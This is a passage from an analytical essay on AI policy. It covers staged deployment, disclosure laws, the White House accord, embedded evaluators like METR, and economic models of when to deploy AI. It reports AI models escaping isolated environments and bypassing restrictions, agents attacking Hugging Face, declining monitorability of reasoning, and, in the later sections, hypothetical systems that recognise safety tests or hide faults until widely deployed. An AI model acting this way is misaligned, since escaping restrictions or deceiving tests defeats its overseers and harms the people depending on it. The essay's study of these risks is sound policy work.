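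The two cases also support the premise, essential to iterative deployment, that dangerous faults appear first in a milder form. The long-running model got round its restrictions to post some research results, and agents of another model soon did similar things on a much larger scale. But a milder fault helps only if people recognise it and stop, and OpenAI had at least three chances to do so between 26 May and 5 July. In his reply to the 2025 post, thezvi had already argued that staged release is worthwhile only if the developer also uses it to find out when to stop.

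A stopping rule written in advance would make this easier. For example, a company could end any run in which an agent reaches the internet from an isolated environment, and restart only after someone outside the team has explained how it happened. Such a rule would have stopped the work on 26 May. It would also stop some harmless runs, and a company racing its competitors will want to relax it. OpenAI says it made the first safeguards for its long-running model deliberately conservative and has since tuned them to interrupt less. That is reasonable if the interruptions were false alarms, but a developer without a written rule can treat an inconvenient alert as another false alarm, as the on-call staff may have done in June.

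How much people learn from the next incident will depend on how much they can see of what the models did. In both cases the models wrote fairly openly about what they were doing, either in their reasoning or in messages to one another, and investigators relied heavily on these records. According to The Stack's *OpenAI admits "monitorability" has tumbled for its new Astra model*, OpenAI's documentation for Astra reports a "substantial decrease" in how well monitors can follow the model's reasoning. If that continues, developers will release more capable systems while observing less of what those systems do, and each round of deployment will reveal fewer of the faults it is supposed to correct.

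## Disclosure and audits before binding limits

The lessons a developer learns from deployment help others only if they hear about them. Most of what the public knows about the agents that attacked Hugging Face comes from OpenAI's reports or from investigators who worked with OpenAI's records. Some people therefore want governments to begin by making developers publish safety plans and test results, report serious incidents and admit outside auditors. Governments would set binding limits later, once this evidence showed which limits were worth having.

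### The evidence dilemma

Bengio and colleagues describe an "evidence dilemma". Governments that act on thin evidence may impose useless rules, but if they wait for better evidence, they may leave society unprotected when the danger arrives.

Governments can easily make either mistake with AI. A government that wrote a law in 2023 might have tied every duty to the computing power used in training, then seen developers make much of their progress with techniques applied after training. But a legislature that waits falls behind quickly. If time horizons double every four months, they grow 64-fold in the two years it might take to pass a bill.

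Disclosure is attractive when no one knows how large the danger is, because governments find out sooner if it is large, and developers have only done some unnecessary paperwork if it is small. But disclosing a risk doesn't reduce it, so anyone who wants disclosure first and limits later is assuming that nothing irreversible will happen in between.

### The dispute over evidence-based policy

In September 2024 California's governor, Gavin Newsom, vetoed SB 1047, a bill meant to prevent catastrophic harm from the largest models. He said that regulation had to be based on empirical evidence and science. The same year, Rishi Bommasani and sixteen other researchers published *A Path for Science- and Evidence-based AI Policy*, arguing that governments should meet a high standard of evidence before adopting "highly committal" policy. All seventeen, joined by three more co-authors, made the case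 again in *Science* in 2025. Their position is reasonable up to a point, since a mistaken ban does more damage than a mistaken reporting rule.

Newsom had also asked for expert advice in the month of his veto. Bommasani, Singer and colleagues (2025) responded with *The California Report on Frontier AI Policy* and summed up their approach as "trust but verify". They noted that AI evaluation is not yet a rigorous science, so they counted modelling, simulations, adversarial testing and the history of other technologies as evidence, as well as harms that have already happened. They backed transparency requirements, legal protection for outside evaluators and whistleblowers, and a system for reporting harm after release. They took no position on any particular bill.

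Casper, Krueger and Hadfield-Menell (2025), in *Pitfalls of Evidence-Based AI Policy*, object that a high bar for evidence can stop the evidence from appearing. The companies that regulation would restrict hold much of that evidence and benefit from keeping it private. When Microsoft's Bing Chat began threatening users in February 2023, the company fixed the problem but never published an account of the cause. Tobacco and fossil fuel companies went further and argued for decades that more research was needed before anyone acted. S. J. Green, a former head of research at British American Tobacco, later called the demand for scientific proof "always a formula for inaction and delay".

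The law can discourage companies from recording dangers. Casper and colleagues quote legal advice against writing them down, because an opposing lawyer may later read the documents to a jury. An engineer who emails a supervisor about a fault therefore creates a liability for the company. If the law required the company to assess and record its risks, a missing record would become a liability too.

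Casper and colleagues distinguish substantive regulation, which limits what developers may do with their systems, from process regulation, which governs how they go about it. In food regulation, a ban on an ingredient is substantive, while a nutrition label requirement is about process. They accept that limited understanding can be a legitimate, though not always decisive, reason to postpone substantive rules. But they think it is a reason to hurry with process rules such as registration, incident reports and outside risk assessments. In February 2025, none of the seven jurisdictions they examined fully required outside assessments.

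They also report that the 2024 article didn't disclose the industry ties of five of its seventeen authors. Readers should know this, but two of the five, Fei-Fei Li and Percy Liang, later helped to produce the California report, which recommends much of what Casper and colleagues want. The comparison with tobacco is also imperfect. Anthropic and OpenAI have published alarming findings about their own models, and a company that sells AI may gain from making it sound powerful. Outsiders can't tell from a company's own account whether it understates or exaggerates the dangers, so they need independent access.

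The two camps therefore agree more than their titles suggest. Both want disclosure now, and both accept that binding limits may need stronger evidence, though neither specifies how much. Critics of a general prohibition object that it has no workable condition for ending, but disclosure without limits has none either. A legislature could write such a condition into the law, for example by having limits take effect automatically if two independent evaluators found that a model could carry out a certain kind of attack.

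### State laws and the White House accord

California passed a milder law, SB 53, in 2025, a year after the veto. It applies most fully to companies that have more than $500 million in yearly revenue and train models with more than 10²⁶ operations. These companies must publish a safety framework, which Stelling and colleagues note must also cover models used only internally. This matters because the main model in the Hugging Face attack was used only internally.

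New York's RAISE Act is similar. It takes effect on 1 January 2027, according to the legal publisher Mondaq's *New York Finalizes RAISE Act For Frontier AI Models* (2026). In his essay *Policy on the AI Exponential* (June 2026), Amodei counts Illinois's SB 315 as a third transparency law and says Anthropic helped pass all three.

The federal government has only a voluntary agreement, the White House Accord on Super Intelligence, which Trump and the heads of six companies signed on 29 September 2026. *Trump, Six AI Giants Sign 'Super Intelligence' Safety Accord* (Mascellino, 2026) describes the accord as having four layers of control and no new regulatory requirements. Each company is to monitor its models, have an internal team check that the monitoring works, hire an outside auditor or evaluator to check it again, and make a board committee responsible for fixing any problems found.

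| | California SB 53 | New York RAISE Act | White House accord |
|---|---|---|---|
| Start | January 2026 | January 2027 | September 2026 |
| Main duty | Publish a safety framework and test results | Much the same | Four layers of internal and outside checks |
| Time to report a critical incident | 15 days | 72 hours | None given |
| Compulsory outside audit | No | No | No, but companies promise one |
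| Who sets the safety standard | The developer | The developer | The companies, meeting together |
| Largest fine | $1 million per violation | $1 million, then $3 million for repeat violations | None |

The state laws allow penalties against a company but don't require it to hire an auditor. The accord does provide for an auditor, but nobody can enforce it. Business Standard's *US AI accord* reports that the accord also doesn't specify a common auditor or a single testing method.

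SB 53 fines a company for breaking its own framework, but Stelling and colleagues point out that it is legally unclear what would count as a breach. More specific promises give a company more ways to break them, so a cautious lawyer will keep them few and vague. Anthropic has written a compliance framework for SB 53 separate from its Responsible Scaling Policy, and only the compliance framework exposes it to a fine. thezvi takes the two documents as a sign that a company will submit one for the law and keep another "for real", though there may be innocent reasons for having both.

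The fine is also small. Suppose a company promises in its framework to run a test that has a one-in-five chance of finding a problem and delaying a release. Even if the state always caught the company skipping it, a $1 million fine would exceed the expected loss from testing only if the delay cost the company less than $5 million. At the end of 2025, OpenAI, Anthropic and xAI were together taking in about $83 million a day. Bad publicity, lawsuits and whistleblowers probably deter them more than the fine does.

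### Whether anyone acts on what developers publish

A disclosure rule is meant to work in three steps. The developer publishes something informative, an outsider learns from it, and someone with the power to change the outcome changes it.

Readers of the published frameworks often can't tell what a company will do, or check afterwards whether it kept its word. Stelling and colleagues found that most companies write "may consider" or "as appropriate" about important actions such as pausing development, and often don't make clear who decides. Some commitments had also weakened between versions without a clear justification. Stelling and colleagues conclude that the frameworks may work better as tools for companies to improve their own practice than as a way for outsiders to hold them to account.

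Immature science explains only part of this. The next table breaks down some of their scores.

| Part of the framework | Median company | Copying the best peers | Gap |
|---|---|---|---|
| Analysing and evaluating risk | 17% | 39% | 22 points |
| Governing risk | 20% | 75% | 55 points |

Even the best companies do badly at analysing risk, where one would expect an immature science to hold them back. But companies also score poorly on steps that need no new science. The median score for having a senior risk officer was 0%, and seven of the twelve companies scored nothing on involving their internal auditors. A legislature could require both steps today.

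Disclosure has had more effect when something went wrong. Sanders, Casar and Amodei all cited the attack on Hugging Face when they called for new restrictions, and Amodei linked to METR's investigation. Outsiders learned from what investigators published, and some changed their position. But the victim, not OpenAI, first disclosed the attack. The earlier escapes in May and June had no outside victim, and the public heard of them only after the attack. An incident-reporting law might not have helped much, because a company can't report an incident whose significance its staff have missed.

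Amodei writes that in 2023 and 2024 nobody knew what form AI risks would take, so a detailed law would probably have missed the most important ones. Anthropic therefore supported transparency, expecting that the resulting evidence would help lawmakers write better-targeted laws. By June 2026 he thought the risks were "clearly here" and wanted compulsory testing, with a government power to block dangerous models. In November he also proposed limits on pace.

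A disclosure-first policy is supposed to end this way. But the main evidence that persuaded him was what Claude Mythos Preview could do to computer security, which Anthropic would have discovered without any disclosure law. Congress has also not followed him. The accord came three months after his essay and left the companies to police themselves.

### Evaluators inside the company

A company that writes an honest report still decides what goes into it. Ball (2026), in *Dario Amodei Wants Two More Years to Understand His Models*, quotes Amodei's admission that "we are still the ones choosing what to include and omit". As a remedy, Amodei proposes embedded evaluators, outsiders who work inside the company with access like an employee's. The Indian Express' *Anthropic co-founder's 3 steps to pace AI development* quotes him as saying they could check "at the level of nuts and bolts" whether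 the company follows the practices it claims to follow.

Anthropic has quickly expanded METR's access. For its 2025 review of an Anthropic risk report, METR relied on internal documents the company selected, written answers to questions and interviews with key staff. On 15 October 2026 Anthropic announced that six METR employees now had company computers, office space and roughly the same internal tools as its own risk assessment teams. According to Infobae's *Anthropic concede a una ONG acceso de empleado* (2026), Anthropic staff may talk to them as they would to a colleague who works on alignment risk.

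CNA's *Anthropic grants outside evaluator METR employee-level access in AI safety push* sets out three levels of access:

- Evaluators at the first level investigate a narrow question and need Anthropic's approval to publish. SecureBio, a biosecurity nonprofit, is reviewing the biological and chemical weapons chapter of the August Risk Report on these terms.
- At the second level they see more and can publish without approval, though Anthropic may redact some passages.
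- At the third level they have the access of an employee, with similar rights to publish. Only METR has reached it.

Anthropic can't veto what METR publishes, but it can remove information in narrow categories fixed in advance. METR may then say publicly whether it thinks the redactions were justified. Customer data, legally privileged material and model architecture are normally off limits. Clubic's *Six évaluateurs indépendants s’installent chez Anthropic* explains that Anthropic fears leaks of the architecture, since evaluators may also work for its competitors. The six evaluators are not allowed to share their work even with METR colleagues on other Anthropic projects.

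The terms improved under pressure. Reuters had reported a few days earlier that Anthropic and OpenAI wanted significant control over what reviewers published, and a person familiar with the talks said Anthropic had since become more open. thezvi still thinks neither company has delivered the employee-like access it promised, because both have intellectual property to hide.

This arrangement has already produced evidence that no published framework would have provided. METR's October estimate put Anthropic close to its own threshold for automated AI research, though only Anthropic decides whether it has crossed that threshold. An embedded evaluator can tell the public that a company is near a limit but cannot make the company stop there.

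Both Amodei and Anthropic compare embedded evaluators to the examiners that regulators place inside large banks, though Anthropic admits the parallel isn't perfect. The most important difference is that bank examiners work for an authority that can give banks orders. METR is there at Anthropic's invitation, and Anthropic could presumably end the arrangement, though doing so would be embarrassing.

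The company also chooses its evaluators. If each auditor had a 10% chance of wrongly approving an unsafe system, and their mistakes were independent, a company that consulted five in private and published only the most favourable opinion would get an approval for such a system 1 − 0.9⁵ = 41% of the time. The Decoder's *Dario Amodei's new essay reads like a Cold War playbook* reports that Anthropic's legislative proposal would prevent this by having someone else rate evaluators and assign them to companies. That seems the right fix, and a legislature could adopt it whatever it decided about binding limits.

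### What an auditor can check

Bank examiners also have a definite number to check, and no comparable number exists for a frontier model. Under international rules, a bank's core equity must be at least 4.5% of its risk-weighted assets. If an examiner finds $4 billion of equity against $100 billion of risk-weighted assets, the bank is $500 million short and can't dispute that as a matter of opinion.

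The Institute for Security and Technology's *MARKUP Democratic Governance of Frontier AI* (2026) points out that a law OpenAI proposed is quite specific about overriding state laws, but much less specific about measurement methods, thresholds and the institutions that would do the assessing. Everything else depends on these, and most of them don't exist yet.

How serious the problem is depends on what the auditor has to decide:

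| Question | What the auditor needs | Available now? |
|---|---|---|
| Does the company follow its own policy? | A policy specific enough to break | Sometimes |
| Are its published statements true? | Access to records, systems and staff | Yes, if the company or a law grants it |
| Would its tests detect a dangerous capability? | Agreed methods, with known error rates | Partly |
| Is the remaining risk acceptable? | A limit on risk and a way to measure it | No |

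Checking whether statements are true is valuable because it can catch ordinary failures. An auditor could have sent test requests through each platform and discovered that Anthropic's biological weapons filters were off, without any theory of how AI models work. Many of OpenAI's failures in the summer of 2026 were also ordinary, such as alerts that nobody followed up on and monitors that weren't running.

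An audit that confirms a company followed its own policy doesn't show whether the policy is good enough, but customers and politicians may take the certificate to mean that the model is safe. The auditor should therefore state which question the audit answered. Under the White House accord, the company decides what its controls are meant to do, and outside evaluators check whether the controls do it.

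### Provisional standards

Karnofsky would not wait for the missing standards. He points out that nuclear regulators assess a limited set of accidents that could damage a reactor's core, and that drug regulators test for effects they define beforehand. AI could in principle automate anything a human mind can do, so its risks are broader and vaguer. Solid and widely accepted ways of managing these risks could take decades to develop, judging by other industries.

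He proposes that companies treat risk management as they treat their products, releasing an early version and improving it as they notice what goes wrong, while researchers continue the slower work. The first versions would be vague and poorly justified. He thinks critics should worry less about this than about how often companies revise their frameworks and whether they list the open questions and eventually resolve them. Policymakers would encourage quick revision instead of choosing between detailed rules and none.

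Auditors could use provisional standards straight away. For example, companies might have to report a model's score both with and without the attempts in which it cheated, or test it with the best existing software harness as well as the standard one. A standard-setter can write such rules, and an auditor can check compliance, without knowing at what point a model becomes dangerous. The standard-setter would replace a rule when a better method appeared.

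The weakness of this approach is that companies can lower a standard when they revise it. Anthropic's pledge to pause was an early version of the kind Karnofsky describes, and the company removed it in a revision. Counting revisions would not distinguish this from an improvement. As a partial remedy, Stelling and colleagues suggest publishing a log of each change and the reason for it. This would work better if someone outside the company had to accept the reason before the change took effect.

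Like safety margins set by judgement, provisional standards should improve fastest with experience where people can see failures directly, such as in security, monitoring and incident response. Further revision will not supply the evidence missing for a limit on acceptable risk, so a government that wants one will have to set it by judgement.

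## Economic models of waiting and learning

Economists have tried to make such judgements more exact by asking how fast people should adopt a technology when nobody yet knows how much harm it does. The earlier decision model compared going ahead now with going ahead a year later, but it left out option value, which is the value of being able to decide again once new information arrives.

### Option value

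Kenneth Arrow and Anthony Fisher described the value of waiting in 1974, using the example of land that developers could not restore once they had built on it. Leaving the land alone for a year keeps open the choice to build on it or preserve it. If people will know more by then, waiting has value even to someone who is risk-neutral, meaning they care only about the average result.

Suppose a technology brings benefits of 10 a year for two years. There is a 30% chance that it is harmful, in which case it also does damage of 30 a year. On average it is worth 10 − 0.3 × 30 = 1 a year. A government that expects to learn nothing should therefore use it at once, for a total of 2, because starting a year late would bring only 1.

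Now suppose the government will find out during the first year whether the technology is harmful, but can't withdraw it once people are using it. Going ahead is still worth 2. If the government waits, it can adopt the technology in the second year if it is safe and reject it otherwise, which is worth 0.7 × 10 = 7. The information raises the value of waiting from 1 to 7, and that increase of 6 is the option value.

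The answer changes if the government can withdraw the technology, or if it learns about the harm only by using the technology:

| | Government can't withdraw it | Government can withdraw it |
|---|---|---|
| Information arrives with time | Go ahead 2, wait 7 | Go ahead 8, wait 7 |
| Information arrives only with use | Go ahead 2, wait 1 | Go ahead 8, wait 1 |

The government should wait in only one of the four cases. Much of the dispute between supporters of a pause and supporters of iterative deployment is about which case describes AI.

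### Learning with time

*Regulating Transformative Technologies* (Acemoglu and Lensman, 2024) models the case that favours waiting. Each sector of the economy can keep an old technology or switch to a new one that improves faster. The new technology may cause a disaster, in which case the sectors using it suffer damage in proportion to how capable it has become, and some can't switch back. People grow more confident that the technology is safe with every year without a disaster, however few sectors have adopted it.

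If both technologies suit every sector equally well, a risk-neutral planner should adopt the new one in a sector when

*Q*ₙ − *Q*ₒ > *μλη* × [*Q*ₒ/(*ρ* − *g*ₒ) + (*D* − 1)*Q*ₙ/(*ρ* − *g*ₙ)]

The left side is what the sector gains this year, the new technology's output *Q*ₙ minus the old one's *Q*ₒ. The right side is the expected loss from getting trapped. It is the product of the chance that a disaster is coming (*μ*), the yearly rate at which it would arrive (*λ*), the chance that the sector couldn't switch back (*η*), and the value of everything the sector would then lose. That value depends on the damage *D* (as a multiple of the sector's output), the discount rate *ρ*, and the growth rates *g* of the two technologies.

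Acemoglu and Lensman illustrate this with a 20% chance of disaster, an average wait of 20 years before it strikes, a one-in-two chance of getting trapped, and damage of one to five times output. The old technology improves by 2% a year. Their formula gives these shares of sectors that should have switched:

| | New technology improves 2.6% a year | New technology improves 3.8% a year |
|---|---|---|
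| After 20 years | 3% | 5% |
| After 30 years | 29% | 14% |
| After 40 years | 78% | 30% |
| All sectors | 43 years | 59 years |

Faster progress eventually calls for slower adoption, but only when the damage from a disaster would exceed the technology's benefits. A technology that improves faster would also do more damage in a disaster, and a short delay sacrifices little of its benefits because most of them lie far in the future. In sectors where the damage would be small, faster progress is a reason to adopt sooner.

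The wait at the start is long because the two technologies begin equally good, and switching gains almost nothing for years. If the new technology began more than 25% better, the safest sectors should adopt it immediately.

Firms adopt too early in this model because they ignore some of the damage they do to others. In one of Acemoglu and Lensman's examples, a firm in the most dangerous sector treats damage of 5 as about 2.2. At the slower rate of progress, it would adopt the technology after about 31 years instead of 43. A tax on each sector could correct this, but the government would need to know the damage in each. A simpler policy is to keep the technology out of the most dangerous sectors until the risk has fallen far enough.

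All of this depends on people learning at the same rate whether or not anyone uses the technology. Acemoglu and Lensman defend this assumption by arguing that people can gradually recognise many misuses without widespread adoption. They add that early adoption might help people learn or increase the risk, and leave both possibilities to later work. Their model fits a school or a bank deciding whether to use AI better than it fits a company deciding whether to train a stronger AI system, since a stolen or misused system can harm sectors that never adopted it.

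### Learning through use

Joshua Gans (2024) changes that assumption in *How Learning About Harms Impacts the Optimal Rate of Artificial Intelligence Adoption*. (He is not the Gan whose calculations about pauses appear above.) His model has two periods, like the example at the start. If AI is harmful, the chance that the government finds out in the first period equals the share of possible use it has allowed, from zero with no use to certainty with full use.

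Suppose the government can withdraw the technology. Let *b* be the yearly benefit, *d* the damage if the technology is harmful, *μ* the chance that it is, and *β* the weight on the second period. The government should allow full use if

*μ* ≤ (1 + *β*)*b*/(*d* + *βb*)

With the numbers from the opening example and equal weight on both years, this limit is 50%. Without learning, it would be *b*/*d*, or 33%. A government that put the chance of harm at 40% would expect to lose 2 in the first year. It should still go ahead, because a 60% chance of gaining 10 in the second year brings the expected total to 4.

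If the government can't withdraw the technology, more use brings more information but also more permanent damage. Gans's payoffs then give a best first-year share of

1/2 + (*b* − *μd*)/(2*βμ*(*d* − *b*))

as long as this lies between 0 and 1 and the whole plan is worth more than nothing. (His manuscript has slips in the printed versions of both formulas, so the ones here come directly from its payoffs.) With a 30% chance of harm, the government should allow 58% of possible use, and with a 35% chance, 46%. Above about 38% it should allow none. If learning were impossible, it would allow everything at 30% and nothing at 35%, so the prospect of learning makes an optimist more cautious and a pessimist bolder.

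The value of a staged release depends heavily on how much a small trial can reveal. In Gans's model, a trial at a tenth of full use has a one-in-ten chance of exposing the harm, and the plan is worth 1.6. If the same trial were certain to expose the harm, the plan would be worth 6.5, nearly as much as waiting for free information. Supporters of staged release in effect assume that small trials reveal most of what matters. Use by a few staff was enough to expose the faults in OpenAI's long-running model, but rare failures may take hundreds of thousands of sessions to find.

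Gans compares this with "lab learning", in which researchers discover harms without public use. He thinks this method suits drugs and buildings better than products that change how people behave. For example, researchers in a laboratory might find that AI makes it harder for schools to assess students, but not how teachers and students would eventually adapt. He still considers better laboratory methods a promising investment because they may be the cheapest way to learn.

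He mainly has job losses, misinformation and cyberattacks in mind, where a government can respond after the first sign of harm. If the first sign were human extinction, there would be no second period in which to apply the lesson.

### Growth against extinction

Jones (2023), in *The A.I. Dilemma*, asks how much risk of extinction people should accept in exchange for faster growth. Nobody learns anything in his model. AI raises consumption by a rate *g* for each year of use, and each year carries a chance *δ* of killing everyone. People should keep using it until

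*v*(*c*) = *g*/*δ*

Here *v*(*c*) is the value of a year of life divided by a year's consumption, *c*. In the United States a year of life is worth about $250,000 and average consumption is about $40,000, so *v* is roughly 6. As people get richer, they value an extra dollar less and their lives more, so *v* rises until further growth no longer justifies the danger.

How fast *v* rises depends on *γ*, which measures how steeply the value of extra consumption falls. When *γ* is 1, every doubling of consumption adds the same amount of well-being, but when *γ* is 2, each doubling closes only half the remaining gap to a ceiling. On Jones's figures, that ceiling is 7 and the average American is already at 6, so even infinite wealth would raise their well-being by only a sixth.

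With growth of 10% a year and a yearly extinction risk of 1%, people should use the AI for 40 years if *γ* is 1. Consumption would grow 55-fold, and humanity would have a one-in-three chance of dying out. If *γ* is 2, they should stop after four and a half years, with a cumulative extinction risk of 4%. If the yearly risk is 2%, they should never start, for either value of *γ*, because *g*/*δ* is then 5, already below 6.

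Jones's second model replaces the yearly risk with a single gamble at the start, and allows for the ordinary growth people would have without AI. The table shows the highest extinction risk worth taking:

| *γ* | 10% growth | 10% growth, and people live twice as long | Infinite consumption |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1.01 | 35% | 57% | 93% |
| 2 | 4.9% | 29% | 7.1% |
| 3 | 1.9% | 26.5% | 2.6% |

Longer lives make such a difference because the benefit is more life, and life is also what is at risk. People may hardly notice a doubling of their consumption, but living to 200 instead of 100 would give them another 100 years of life.

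Giving more weight to the future can raise or lower the acceptable risk. With infinite consumption and *γ* at 2, it lowers the acceptable risk from 7% to 3%, because extinction would destroy more that people value. If AI also doubles lifespans, the acceptable risk rises from 30% to 91%, because every later generation would live longer too. Part of this increase comes from holding the birth rate constant, which means that longer lives make the population grow permanently faster. In a simpler example without this population effect, Jones still gets an acceptable risk of 50%.

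He treats a 10% chance that everyone dies as no worse than the certain death of a tenth of the population. Many people would disagree, and would accept less risk than his table allows. He also leaves out safety research and the option of waiting until the risk is lower. Houlden (2024), in *‘The AI Dilemma: Growth vs Existential Risk’*, extended the model to include pauses. In August 2025 Houlden reported an error in his code. In the corrected version, a pause is optimal in some cases.

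### The timing of superintelligence

In *Optimal Timing for Superintelligence*, Bostrom (2026) considers only people alive now. He compares building superintelligence to risky surgery for an otherwise fatal condition, since everyone will die without it. The average person has about 40 years left. If superintelligence cured ageing, so that people of every age died at the rate of healthy 20-year-olds, life expectancy would be about 1,400 years. If the only choice were to launch now or never, launching would increase average life expectancy as long as the risk of death were below 1 − 40/1,400, or about 97%.

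With the option of waiting, the threshold is much lower. Suppose the risk from a launch starts at *p* and safety research reduces it at a rate *r*. Let *m*₀ be the present death rate, 1 in 40 a year, and *m*₁ the rate after a successful launch, 1 in 1,400. The wait that maximises life expectancy is

*t* = (1/*r*) × ln[*p*(*m*₀ + *r*)/(*m*₀ − *m*₁)]

or zero if this is negative. Some values are:

| Yearly fall in the risk | Starting risk 5% | Starting risk 20% | Starting risk 50% |
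|---|---|---|---|
| 1% | No wait | No wait | No wait |
| 10% | No wait | 8 months | 9 years |
| 50% | 7 months | 2.6 years | 3.9 years |

Waits are longest when the starting risk is high and safety research makes fairly slow progress. Waiting is pointless if the research achieves almost nothing, and a long wait is unnecessary if it works quickly. Discounting future years at 3% lengthens the eight-month wait to 2.6 years, because it makes the distant centuries that people hope to gain worth less.

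Bostrom expects safety research to go fastest once developers have the finished system to study. He therefore favours reaching that point quickly and then pausing for months or a few years before full deployment. If regulators imposed a pause too early, people might not accept another when it mattered, and an exemption for national security could push the work into the military. Häggström, in *Full speed ahead*, calls this kind of accelerationism abhorrent. Bostrom says the analysis doesn't support any particular policy on its own.

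The recommendation depends heavily on leaving out future people. *A Simple Model of AGI Deployment Risk* (Binder, 2021) instead weighs the risk of launching against the risk that something else destroys humanity first. Suppose the only aim is for humanity to survive, and the other risk is 0.1% a year (an invented figure). If the launch risk starts at 20% and falls by 10% a year, the best wait is 29 years instead of eight months. Deaths of people alive today no longer count against waiting, because others would replace them.

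Bostrom made a similar point in 2003, when he argued that even very long delays could be worthwhile if they reduced existential risk. In a note at the start of the online version of *Optimal Timing for Superintelligence*, he says he had planned to analyse the question from this perspective too, and that the best date overall depends on factors he left out.

### Assumptions that reverse the answer

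| Model | How the danger becomes clearer or smaller | Recommendation | What would reverse it |
|---|---|---|---|
| Acemoglu and Lensman | Time passes without a disaster | Adopt slowly | People learn only through use, or can always switch back |
| Gans | People use the technology | Start sooner, in order to learn | Researchers can learn as much without use, and people can't undo the harm |
| Jones | It doesn't | Take little risk if *γ* is 2 or more | AI greatly lengthens lives, or *γ* is close to 1 |
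| Bostrom | Safety research continues | Launch fairly soon, after a short pause | Future people count as much as present ones |

Some of these assumptions are about factual questions that people could investigate, such as how much a small trial reveals. Others are about values, such as how much weight to give people who don't yet exist. No experiment could determine that weight, although surveys and market prices give some evidence about *γ*.

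### Rivals

None of the four models includes developers racing each other. The firms in Acemoglu and Lensman's model ignore part of the damage they do, but they don't hurry to beat a competitor. Bostrom discusses rivals in his text and suggests that a leading developer could use some of its lead for safety work, but his equations have a single decision-maker.

In the opening example, a rival could reduce the option value of waiting. Suppose a developer can learn the truth by waiting a year, but with probability *k* a rival releases the same technology first. The damage then happens whatever the developer does, so the developer only loses a year of benefits by waiting. If it counts all the damage but only its own benefits, waiting is worth 7 − 15*k* and going ahead is still worth 2. It should wait only if *k* is below one in three.

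A government that could stop both companies would get the full 7, which is the economic argument for a binding rule. But a pause by one company may still be useful when it has rivals. *Agreements Have a Clock*, the 2026 model described earlier, includes rivals, and in one of its scenarios a well-timed pause by the leader alone still removed much of the risk, though the model's inputs are also assumptions.

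### Systems that hide their faults

In the models with learning, people treat the absence of bad news as good news. That is a mistake if a dangerous system's faults can stay hidden. In the opening example, suppose a harmful system has a chance *h* of looking safe throughout the year of waiting. Waiting is then worth 7 − 6*h*. If half of harmful systems look safe all year, waiting is worth 4, which is still better than going ahead. If all of them do, waiting is worth 1 and has no option value.

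Acemoglu and Lensman's planner initially puts the chance of disaster at 20% and lowers it to 8% after 20 years without one. If half of all dangerous systems caused no disaster until nearly everyone depended on them, the planner should still put the chance at about 15% after those 20 years, and should never lower it below 11%, however many more years passed without a disaster.

Bostrom's most elaborate model includes safety tests, and developers launch a system sooner if it keeps passing them. A system with an 80% chance of causing catastrophe fails four tests in five, so testing would normally expose it quickly. But a system that recognised the tests and passed them all would be launched early. Small-scale use wouldn't expose a scheming system either if it waited for wider use before acting. In such cases, time and trials are worth much less than research into detecting concealment. None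 of the four models represents that research separately.

### The missing probabilities

The models also depend on an assumed probability of disaster. Acemoglu and Lensman took a median of about 10% from a survey of AI experts about existential risk, then doubled it to cover lesser misuses. Jones describes his yearly risks as "completely made up". For his model with tests, Bostrom gives equal weight to seven values from 1% to 99%.

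The models can still show when a disagreement about the probability matters. Suppose the AI experts' range from the earlier forecasting tournament, 0.25% to 12%, applied to a single launch. In Bostrom's basic model, with risk falling by 10% a year, every expert in that range should favor launching at once, because waiting is better only if the risk is above about 19%. In Jones's second model, with *γ* at 2 and no gain in lifespan, the highest acceptable risk is 4.9%, so experts at the low end of the range should go ahead and those at the high end should refuse. If the aim is humanity's survival and the risk from other dangers is 0.1% a year, someone who believes 0.25% should launch immediately and someone who believes 12% should wait 24 years.
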